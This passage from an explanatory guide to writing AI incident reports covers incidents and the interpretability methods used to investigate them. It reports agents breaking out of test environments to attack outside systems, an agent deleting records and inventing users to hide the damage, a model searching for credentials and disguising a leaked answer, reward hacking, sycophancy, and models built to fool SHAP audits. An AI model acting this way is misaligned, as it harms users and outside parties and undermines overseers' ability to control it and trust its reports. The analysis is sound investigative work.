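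But a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy setting, so switching it off could not fix the problem completely. OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause.

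A design-level account can trace a pattern to four places, and many failures involve more than one of them:

- **Configuration.** Did the prompt, tools, permissions or network settings differ from what the company intended? Investigators can correct the setting and rerun the system, often within hours, so this is a sensible place to start.
- **Data.** Did the model learn from examples of the behaviour, or from too few examples of the right one? Investigators can find out by retraining, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2.
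- **Training.** Did a reward signal or a practice task favour the behaviour? Comparing saved copies of the model from before and after a training stage can show when the behaviour appeared.
- **Safeguards.** Which check should have caught the failure, and why did it not? Investigators can put the failed case through the check again.

A missing safeguard explains why a failure reached the public, but not why the system failed. The safeguard may also have been present but checked the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, discusses a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted 1,206 executives' records and invented 4,000 users to cover up the damage. Huang argues that "the agent misbehaved" hides the more useful question of why human oversight didn't prevent this. Such tools ask people to approve single operations, but the harm came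 from a long sequence of them that each looked reasonable. A board that had heard only about misbehaviour might have funded more approval requests, and the user would have approved more reasonable-looking steps. Huang prefers tools that ask the user to approve the intended result before the work starts. The diagnosis is plausible, though Huang relies largely on press accounts and does not test it.

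For each proposed cause, writers should check whether the failure also happened without it. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve its task within the intended limits. Other agents behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed, so AISI lists the prompt as a contributing factor and states that it does not fully explain the behaviour.

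Claims about training are harder to test. Anthropic suspected that flawed practice tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, partly caused its incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model did not behave as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

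The experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they did so in the real incidents. Anthropic had tried to remove flawed tasks from the training of its ordinary models and does not know how much the remaining ones mattered. Unless it retrains one of the models involved without the remaining flawed tasks, an incident report could say only that they "may have contributed".

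### OpenAI's two posts on sycophancy

OpenAI describes the fault in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o as sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, began to withdraw it on 28 April and published two explanations within a week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts, let more users test models before release and give users more control over the chatbot's personality. It did not explain how the update had passed its checks. It also promised to expand its evaluations to find "issues beyond sycophancy", so a reader could easily have assumed that OpenAI already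 tested for sycophancy before release.

It did not, as OpenAI admitted on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The post also gives a more specific cause. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and the other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

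During this stage of training, the model writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and the training procedure makes highly rated responses more likely. The procedure combines the ratings, so adding a new signal can change the result even if the old one stays the same. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so training favours flattery. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points could therefore cause the failure together, even though each would look harmless when assessed separately.

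The May post also gives much more detail about the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

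An oversight body could have made several decisions with the May post that the April post did not support:

| Decision | Fact in the May post that supports it |
|---|---|
| Require a sycophancy test before every release | OpenAI had no such test in its release process |
| Allow expert testers' doubts to block a release | Some testers had doubts, and OpenAI released the update anyway |
| Check other models for the same fault | The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
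| Require notice of small updates | OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance |

The May post also casts doubt on one of the repairs from April, more testing by users. A board that had read only the April post might have approved this repair, but users had already tested the update and liked it, so more tests of the same kind would probably have produced the same result.

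The causal claims in the May post are still tentative. OpenAI calls them an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". Withdrawing the whole update could not show which part was responsible, and OpenAI does not report testing this by retraining the model without the thumbs signal. It also does not say how often the model gave sycophantic answers, before or after the update. Without that rate, a regulator could not estimate how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had received harmful advice, or set a limit for the next version.

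Outside readers noticed the difference between the posts. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the April post "relatively thin" but compared the May post to a good report on a service outage. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* criticized the April post more harshly. It also cited press stories about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced and asked how often this happens.

### Labels that do not explain

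A technical term in an incident report can look like a cause when it only renames the failure. "The chatbot invented a refund rule because of hallucination" gives no cause, since hallucination is the usual word for a model's inventing things. A medical student in a Molière play makes the same mistake when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to put people to sleep. A writer can check for this mistake by replacing the term with its definition. If the sentence then repeats itself, the report still needs an explanation.

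"Reward hacking" often fails this check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the term for completing tasks in unintended ways that earn a higher reward or make it easier to earn, so saying that agents cheated because of reward hacking adds very little. But OpenAI also reports that complex cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs and that training then reinforced it. This is a possible cause, and a board could ask what OpenAI had done about it.

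A label can also suggest a cause that nobody has established. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, and mentions responses that exploit quirks in the people who rate them. That definition fits the thumbs signal at OpenAI quite well. But a chatbot might also agree with everything because its system prompt tells it to be supportive. A company with this definition in mind might then look for a training fault and never check the prompt.

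Labels are still useful for grouping incidents and drawing attention to them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* reports that in December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) adds that the attorneys general expect companies to meet their legal duties when designing a product and to keep monitoring it after release. They could hardly have addressed so many companies at once without a shared name for the problem.

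But the report has to name the pattern correctly. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI, Google Under Fire, US Attorneys General Demand Urgent Fix* covers the same letter under a headline about "hallucinating chatbots". A company could reduce hallucination by giving its chatbot reliable documents to consult, but this would not necessarily stop the chatbot from praising a user's plan to give up medication. The letter also asked for independent audits to look for signs of sycophantic or delusional outputs, and an auditor would need to know which conversations to check.

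### Three disclosures with different causes

A pattern can also be too broad because it covers failures that need different repairs. The summer 2026 disclosures all fit the sentence "During a cybersecurity test, AI agents acted without permission against outside systems or people." In all three, testers had also switched off or reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. But the agents reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI (2026) had isolated its test environment and the models broke out of it, whereas Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake and AISI had opened one on purpose.

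| | OpenAI, 21 July | Anthropic, 30 July | AISI, 4 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Restricted, but the models broke through | Open, although Anthropic believed it was closed | Open on purpose |
| What the company or institute noticed | Unusual activity, which its security team was investigating | Suspicious runs in a review of old test records | Unusual data leaving its systems |
| Repair for the access problem | Stronger isolation | A check of the connection before every test | Narrower access, with live monitoring |

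If a regulator had ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI to disconnect their tests from the internet, the order would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI had already tried to do this. An order to check that the settings were as intended would have helped Anthropic but not AISI, whose settings were already as intended. A legal commentary on Mondaq therefore describes the incidents as three distinct failure modes and warns that confusing them will lead to the wrong remedy.

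This is right about internet access, but the incidents may have more in common in how the models behaved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with one another came from the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Some of AISI's agents wrongly believed that their task had no permitted solution, and in two of Anthropic's three incidents the model had failed to reach its intended target. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. That repair could help all three organisations, and a regulator who treated the incidents as unrelated might miss it. So a writer should group incidents by the repair they need, which may put the same incident in more than one group.

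Anthropic's explanation changed as it looked beyond the internet connection. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up rather than in the model's goals or values. It had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, so Claude had some reason to think that the systems it found were not real. By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed the models for motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep a convenient belief, and for a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

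The July disclosure already gave a reason to look for causes beyond the open connection. When there were signs that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. The open connection explains how all three reached real systems, but not why only one of them stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against reading too much into this difference, because the models were doing different tests.

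People may still find an early explanation after the company has revised it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, still attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments, although it dates from the day after Anthropic's August post. Although an AI system generated the text and the OECD does not present it as its official view, a regulator who searched the database would find only the operational cause. A company that revises its explanation should state clearly which earlier claim the new one replaces.

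### Motive words

Many accounts of these incidents use words such as "wanted", "cheated" and "rogue", which critics say shift blame from the developer to the software. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that models have no agency, malice or free will. He thinks that "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat and distracts them from limiting what their agents can reach. Montel's employer sells security products, but the danger he describes is real, since a board that believes a machine rebelled may not ask who left a connection open. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach also rejects "rogue" and separates what the models did from what the system around them permitted.

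However, the companies did not always choose the word "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as calling the event a "significant security incident". OpenAI's announcement describes the models as "hyperfocused" and says they sought information to "cheat", but does not call them rogue. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* uses the word for the AISI tests, but AISI itself wrote of "unsanctioned" actions. A company should expect journalists to supply a motive if its own report leaves the behaviour unexplained.

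Defenders of motive words reply that these words help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but it is far quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and will choose a good move. For Dennett, the success of such predictions justifies talking about beliefs and desires, whether or not the computer has a human-like inner life.

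Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, makes a similar case in *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with Dwarkesh. She points out that developers first train models to imitate human writing and then train them to pursue goals creatively, and thinks it would be silly not to talk about the models' motives. Within hours, the agents in the attack had an answer that would have passed their test, but they kept working for days because they expected the scoring program to reject it. Saying they "wanted to pass the test" predicts this, while saying they "were looking for the answer" suggests they would have stopped.

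The two sides disagree less than it seems. Montel himself describes models as "trying to fulfill the objectives we set for them", which is a statement about goals. Cotra says the models' drives are in many ways alien, so she does not think every human motive applies to them. Saying that a model has a goal also doesn't settle who is to blame, just as a dog's owner is still responsible for leaving the gate open even if the dog wanted the neighbour's chickens.

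A motive word earns its place in a report if it predicts something that a plain description of the behaviour does not, and if investigators have checked that prediction. Even then, the writer should name the design decision that made the behaviour possible in the same paragraph. The rule gives different results for different words:

- "Wanted to pass the test" is acceptable for the Hugging Face agents, because it explains why they continued after they had the answer. The report should add that OpenAI had given them tasks that may have been impossible.
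- "Cheated" requires a limit that the system recognised and ignored. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, so "unsanctioned" is more accurate there.
- "Rogue" suggests a rebellion against people, and a reader might expect the agents to have made careful plans to evade human oversight. According to Cotra, the Hugging Face agents barely thought about humans at all. The word should stay out of the report.

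Anthropic's explanation, "motivated reasoning", is not yet established. The models may have been looking for an excuse to continue, or the false statement about internet access may have confused them. Investigators could test this by giving a model equally strong evidence that its targets are real in two versions of a task, one where accepting the evidence means it has to stop and one where it can carry on. The model should accept the evidence about equally often in both versions if confusion is the cause, but more often when it can carry on if motivated reasoning is. Until someone runs this test, a report should say only that the models "concluded that they were in a simulation, despite signs that they were not".

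## Writing the mechanistic account

A confused model and a model looking for an excuse may write much the same thing before acting, so behaviour alone may not settle whether Anthropic was right about motivated reasoning. Investigators can also examine what happens inside the model. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have put significant effort into such investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading the chain of thought may become less useful, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

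Most of these methods need white-box access, so a company that uses another firm's model has to ask the developer for results and judge how much they prove.

### When ordinary software is at fault

Checking the surrounding software first can make it unnecessary to study the model's internal states. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the systems that serve Claude.

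| Fault | What went wrong | Extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected the routing, starting on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | From 25 August, a wrong setting caused errors such as Thai words in English answers | Three models, for between four and nine days; no share given | Reversed the change on 2 September |
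| Word selection | New code in late August exposed a hidden bug that sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share given | Reversed the change in September, then replaced the selection method |

The word-selection fault needs the most explanation. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picks at random among the most likely ones. Some of Anthropic's servers used a fast approximation to find the most likely tokens, and in certain configurations it returned completely wrong results. A December 2024 workaround for a related problem happened to hide this bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and the bug began to affect users.

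Anthropic was right to explain the software in this much detail and to leave out features and circuits. A search for a "Thai" feature inside Claude would have missed the wrong setting on the servers. A pattern-level sentence, such as "Claude sometimes gives worse answers", would have hidden three separate faults, each with its own repair. Anthropic also matched its wording to its evidence. It confirmed that the word-selection bug affected Haiku 3.5, but wrote only that the bug could have affected Sonnet 4, where engineers had failed to reproduce it.

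The postmortem is weaker on how many answers were affected. It gives no figure for two of the faults, so a business customer could not estimate how much work to recheck. The routing figures are better because they count users as well as requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests alone would have made the fault look much rarer than it was for users.

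### Dividing a score among the inputs

For models that score people or transactions, investigators often use feature attribution, which divides a score among the model's inputs. These inputs, called features, are facts such as a date or an amount, unlike the internal features of a language model. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for sharing a reward among players who earned it together.

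Suppose a fraud model gives an ordinary claim 10 points. A blank date alone raises the score to 30, a new bank account alone leaves it at 10, and the two together raise it to 50. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each input's increases. If the blank date comes first, it adds 20 points and the new account adds another 20. If the account comes first, it adds nothing and the blank date adds 40. The averages are 30 points for the date and 10 for the account.

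A report could then state, "The blank date accounts for 30 of the 40 points by which this claim exceeded an ordinary one." But filling in the date would have lowered the score by 40 points, from 50 back to 10, so the report could not give 30 points as the effect of filling it in. The Court of Justice thought it might be enough to explain what would have changed the result. A claimant who wants that explanation needs a rerun with the date filled in.

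The result also depends on which claims the agency uses for comparison. At the benefits agency, a blank date adds 2.33 to the log-odds of a flag. If the agency compares an undated claim with claims that all have dates, SHAP attributes the full 2.33 to the blank. If it uses all claims received after the update, 13.75% of which had no date, SHAP attributes only about 2.01, because the average for those claims already includes some of the effect. The report should name the comparison group, as it should for a rate.

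Explanation methods can disagree with one another, and a developer can game them. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes how Slack and colleagues built models that made biased predictions but received harmless-looking SHAP explanations. SHAP usually tests a model with artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that recognises those inputs and makes unbiased predictions for them. *TRACE* also reports that LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision, can explain the same decision differently on each run because it samples at random.

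Pathak proposes checking whether SHAP and LIME rank the inputs in the same order. With four inputs there are six pairs to compare. If the methods agree on five pairs and disagree on one, the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1. A low score is a good reason not to name a main cause, but a high score is weaker evidence for naming one, because both methods rely on artificial inputs and a model built to respond differently to such inputs can make both misleading. An auditor would learn more by rerunning real cases with one input changed, since these are harder for such a model to distinguish from ordinary cases.

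### Reading a language model's internal states

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Investigators have several ways of reading them.

A probe is a simple classifier that investigators train to detect one concept in a model's activations. It can show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Probes also make mistakes. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026), which covers the model's tests and risks, describes a probe for detecting whether the model thought it was being tested. Researchers built it from the average difference in activations between prompts that announced a test and the same situations without the announcement. The probe was somewhat noisy and agreed only weakly with another method.

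A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is an interpretation. An active "cheating" feature doesn't mean the model is cheating, since it may be reading about cheating or writing a story about it. Anthropic had to filter out such cases when it used features to search training records for worrying behaviour.

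An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to one output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to study a misreported result. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which Claude had computed while reading the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. This supports the view that Claude relied on its own earlier answer, a simpler explanation than an attempt to deceive the user.

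The same researchers also tried to translate activations directly into words. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the rebuilt version matches the original, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions often include false details, so the researchers trust broad themes more than specifics and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

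They used this method on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was, for example, Russian. In five such conversations, the language the model would switch to appeared in the descriptions well before the switch. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

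Thai words in Claude's English answers came from a server setting, while entire answers in Russian probably came from training data. Both fit the pattern "Claude sometimes uses the wrong language", but they need different fixes. The researchers do not describe retraining the model to confirm the cause of the Russian answers.

### Changing the internal states

To show that a feature contributed to a behaviour, investigators have to change the feature. They can strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, which is called steering, or remove it, which is called ablation. They should make the same change to randomly chosen features as a control, because any large change to a model's internal activity can disrupt its behaviour.

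A feature's effect on a model's behavior may not be the obvious one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the feature, the model searched less and worked on its task by ordinary means. It also searched less when they strengthened the feature, because it refused to continue more often. The researchers suspect that the feature represents both the risky idea and its bad associations. If investigators wrote only that "the risky-code feature caused the search", readers would expect the model to search more when the feature was stronger.

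The table shows how much a writer can claim based on each method. The quoted sentences and figures are invented, and all but the first concern the furniture shop's chatbot.

| Method | What it can show | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How a score divides among the inputs, relative to a comparison group | "Compared with an ordinary claim, the blank date accounts for 30 of the 40 extra points." |
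| Probe | That the activations contain certain information | "When the chatbot made the promise, its activations contained the information that the brand was well known." |
| Sparse autoencoder | That a feature was active | "A feature that usually responds to familiar names was active in 54 of the 60 false promises." |
| Attribution graph | Which features probably contributed to one output | "In the three conversations we traced, this feature appears to have contributed more than the policy text did." |
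| Steering or ablation | Whether changing a feature changes the behaviour | "When we suppressed the feature, false promises fell from 60 to 12 in 200 runs. Suppressing random features made no difference." |

### OpenAI's persona features

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects other than code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

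They looked for the mechanism in four steps:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions. They kept the 1,000 features that looked most interesting because their activity had increased.
2. They strengthened each of these features in the original model and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
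3. They weakened the ten features in the misaligned models, which then gave fewer malicious answers.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". They think a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. This would explain how fine-tuning on bad car advice could lead a model to suggest bank robbery.

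Further training on correct code reversed the behaviour in 35 steps, leaving 0.1% of answers misaligned (a single ambiguous case). The paper gives the number of correct examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, and the writers of an incident report should resolve such a discrepancy before an auditor finds it. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but the resulting model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on correct code. A company that tested only for malicious answers could therefore miss part of the original fault.

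OpenAI could have tried repairing the model with correct examples without knowing about the toxic persona feature. The feature was more useful for detecting the problem early. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, it was already more active, although the standard test still found no malicious answers. A board would therefore need to know about the feature to decide how to monitor future training, but not to decide whether to retrain the model.

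Incident investigators will usually have a harder task than Wang and colleagues, who note that they already knew which behaviour they were looking for, could reproduce it easily, and only had to compare the model before and after a short period of training. An investigator may have one strange transcript and a model that has been through months of training.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on four openly available models. In the largest, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In the other three, features selected for their meaning produced misaligned answers at average rates between 2.2% and 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for random features used as a control. The low averages show that most of the selected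 features had very little effect, even though their names sounded relevant.

They found that, in two of the models, weakening the features that were best at producing the behaviour did not reliably suppress it. A company that has only tested strengthening a feature should therefore not promise that weakening it will fix the problem. They also fine-tuned models on web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, but this did not reliably cause misalignment, so a report should not blame part of the training data merely because it activates a suspicious feature.

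### A leaked answer and a cover-up

The Claude Mythos Preview system card also shows what interpretability can add to a transcript. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote too broad a search, which returned the answer. The model submitted this number without saying where it came from. It also deliberately widened the margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

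Anyone could see the cover-up in the transcript, because the model had written out its reason. It was less clear whether the search had been an accident. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the search was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. When the model wrote that it had seen the answer unintentionally, features for rationalising theft were active, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat dishonest excuse.

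The evidence about the search is useful because tighter database permissions would probably prevent another accident, but not necessarily a deliberate search. However, it is fairly weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders can have unpredictable gaps, so the model might have been looking for the answer without any named feature showing it. Anthropic also describes only one such episode and does not report testing it by steering. A report could say, "We found no internal sign that the model was looking for the answer when it wrote the search."

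The features that became active later mostly confirm what the model had already written. Such features would matter far more if a model concealed something without writing down its reason.

A writer should also be careful with the word "aware". In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. Directors could easily take this to mean that the model knew it was doing wrong. Anthropic had been more precise in April about the search for login credentials, when it reported signs that the model represented the actions as unsafe but no clear evidence that it knew they were explicitly wrong. Writing "features associated with rule-breaking were active" is less vivid than writing "the model was aware", but it makes clear what the investigators observed.

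Sometimes the internal evidence leads back to the design level. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview before and after the later stages of its training and found that cheating on tasks and overeager actions had become more common. The researchers struggled to link these changes to particular features, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different stages of training. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviour. A board would find "We rewarded very similar actions in training" more useful than a list of features, because the company can change what it rewards.

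### Testing a simple account against the network

A mechanistic account in a report is always much simpler than the network it describes. Causal abstraction tests whether the two match. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) sets out when a simple causal model is a proper abstraction of a detailed one. This requires translating both the states and the interventions of the detailed model into those of the simple one. For every intervention the account covers, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simple account.

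*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) describes an experiment for testing a mechanistic account. Researchers run the network on one input and save part of its internal state. They then run it on another input, replace the same part of the state with the saved version, and compare the output with the account's prediction. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the output matches the prediction.

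Suppose the agency has a simpler fraud model and explains it this way: "The model checks whether the date is missing, checks separately whether the claim shares a bank account with another claim, and flags the claim if either is true." Investigators think that a particular group of units stores the result of the date check. They take four claims and copy these units' values from each claim into each of the others, which makes twelve swaps. The table gives the account's predictions and the two cases in which the network behaved differently from the prediction.

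| Claim that receives the units | Units from A | Units from B | Units from C | Units from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dated, own account | – | Flag | No flag (network flags) | Flag |
| B: undated, own account | No flag | – | No flag (network flags) | Flag |
| C: dated, shared account | Flag | Flag | – | Flag |
| D: undated, shared account | Flag | Flag | Flag | – |

The network agrees with the account in ten of the twelve swaps (83%), but this figure overstates the evidence for the account. In eight of the swaps, the account predicts no change in the result, so units that had nothing to do with dates would still score 67%. The account predicts a change in the other four, and the network agrees in three of them. The report should give this figure as well as the total.

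Both misses happened with units from claim C, which has a date but shares a bank account. The units therefore probably carry some information about shared accounts as well as dates, so "checks separately" may be wrong. The investigators could look for a smaller group of units that carries only the date, or drop "separately" from the report.

### More than one account can pass

Even if an account gets a perfect score, another account may also be correct. For example, a network that answers yes when exactly one of two conditions is true might check that at least one is true and then that they are not both true. It could always get the same answer by looking for the first without the second, then for the second without the first.

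Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that looking inside a network may not yield a single explanation of its behaviour. They trained small networks on simple logical tasks and searched for every explanation that met the usual standards. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that even a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one procedure could also pass the causal abstraction test, and the same procedure could match different parts of a network. Researchers call this non-identifiability.

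One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the system will do and helps people control it. This seems right for incident reports as long as all the explanations that fit the evidence lead to the same repair. If they lead to different repairs, a company that cannot investigate further can choose a repair that would work whichever explanation is correct. The writer can also describe "a mechanism that accounts for the failure" rather than "the mechanism".

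Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The test depends on how investigators translate the network's internal states into the steps of the account. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any procedure if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They also showed this with language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. These models scored 100% because a complicated enough translation can itself perform the computation that the account attributes to the network.

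Restricting companies to simple translations, such as the fixed group of units in the agency's test, assumes that networks store information in a simple way, and nobody knows how often they do. A company can at least choose the translation before it sees the results, test it on new inputs and repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy also scores well, the result is not evidence of how the trained model works.

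### Main text, annex or neither

A mechanism belongs in the main text if it would change the reader's decision and an intervention supports it. If the evidence is weaker but the mechanism still affects the choice of repair, the writer can include it with a clear warning. A mechanism belongs in an annex if it only confirms what the pattern-level and design-level accounts already establish, or if an auditor needs it to check the work. The annex should give the model version, the method, the controls, the number of runs and the cases where the account was wrong.

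The report should leave out feature names that nobody tested by steering and descriptions of activations that nobody confirmed in another way, unless it needs them to explain a doubt. Such findings should stay in the investigation file because irrelevant technical detail can make an explanation more appealing to readers.

| Finding | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's routing error | Main text | Customers need it to work out whether the fault affected them |
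| The details of the word-selection bug | Annex | Engineers can check them, but a board would make the same decision without them |
| The toxic persona feature | Main text for a decision on monitoring, annex for a decision on retraining | It gave an early warning, but the retraining worked without it |
| No sign that Mythos Preview was looking for the leaked answer | Main text, with a warning that the evidence is weak | It affects whether tighter database permissions would be enough |
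| A "guilt and shame" feature that was active when Mythos Preview emptied files it had no tool to delete | Investigation file | The faulty training task explains the behaviour, and readers might conclude that the model felt guilty |

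## Whether leaving out detail improves understanding

The benefits agency's directors would find a few sentences about missing dates easier to read than a technical annex, but they could still draw the wrong conclusion from the short version. Whether it helps them understand the failure depends partly on what understanding is, which philosophers dispute. It also depends on how readers respond to different amounts of detail, which psychologists and computer scientists have tested.

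### Knowing a cause and understanding it

A director can repeat that "the model over-flagged claims with no date" without understanding the failure. Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that understanding why something happened means grasping a correct explanation of it, and that grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. He imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. If this person can't see how Newton's laws entail Kepler's, they don't understand why Kepler's laws hold. A board that accepts its engineers' conclusion without following the reasoning is in much the same position. The board may be right to trust them, but it would not notice a gap in their argument.

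The philosopher Alison Hills describes grasping as a set of abilities. On her view, people who understand why something happened can use the connection between cause and effect as well as state it. The table applies her list of abilities to the agency.

| Ability | Question for a director | Answer that shows the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Does the report blame the paper forms? | No, it blames the missing dates, which were most common on paper claims. |
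| Give the explanation in one's own words | What went wrong? | The software dropped some dates, and the model is more likely to flag a claim without one. |
| Work out the effect from the cause | What did losing 5,500 dates do? | It led to about 1,430 extra flags. |
| Do the same for a changed case | An office receives 1,000 claims, 200 of them undated. How many will the model flag? | About 92, instead of 40. |
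| Find the cause of the effect, or of a similar one | Another office's flag rate has risen from 4% to 17%. What would you check first? | Whether about half of its claims have lost their dates. |

A director with a good memory could pass the first three tests by repeating the report, but the last two require an answer that the report doesn't contain. The last two are also fairer to people who understand more than they can say. The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the example of someone who has played with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and now sees why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but can't put it into words. Strevens accepts that this person understands. Similarly, a director who struggles to restate an explanation may still know what the AI model would do next.

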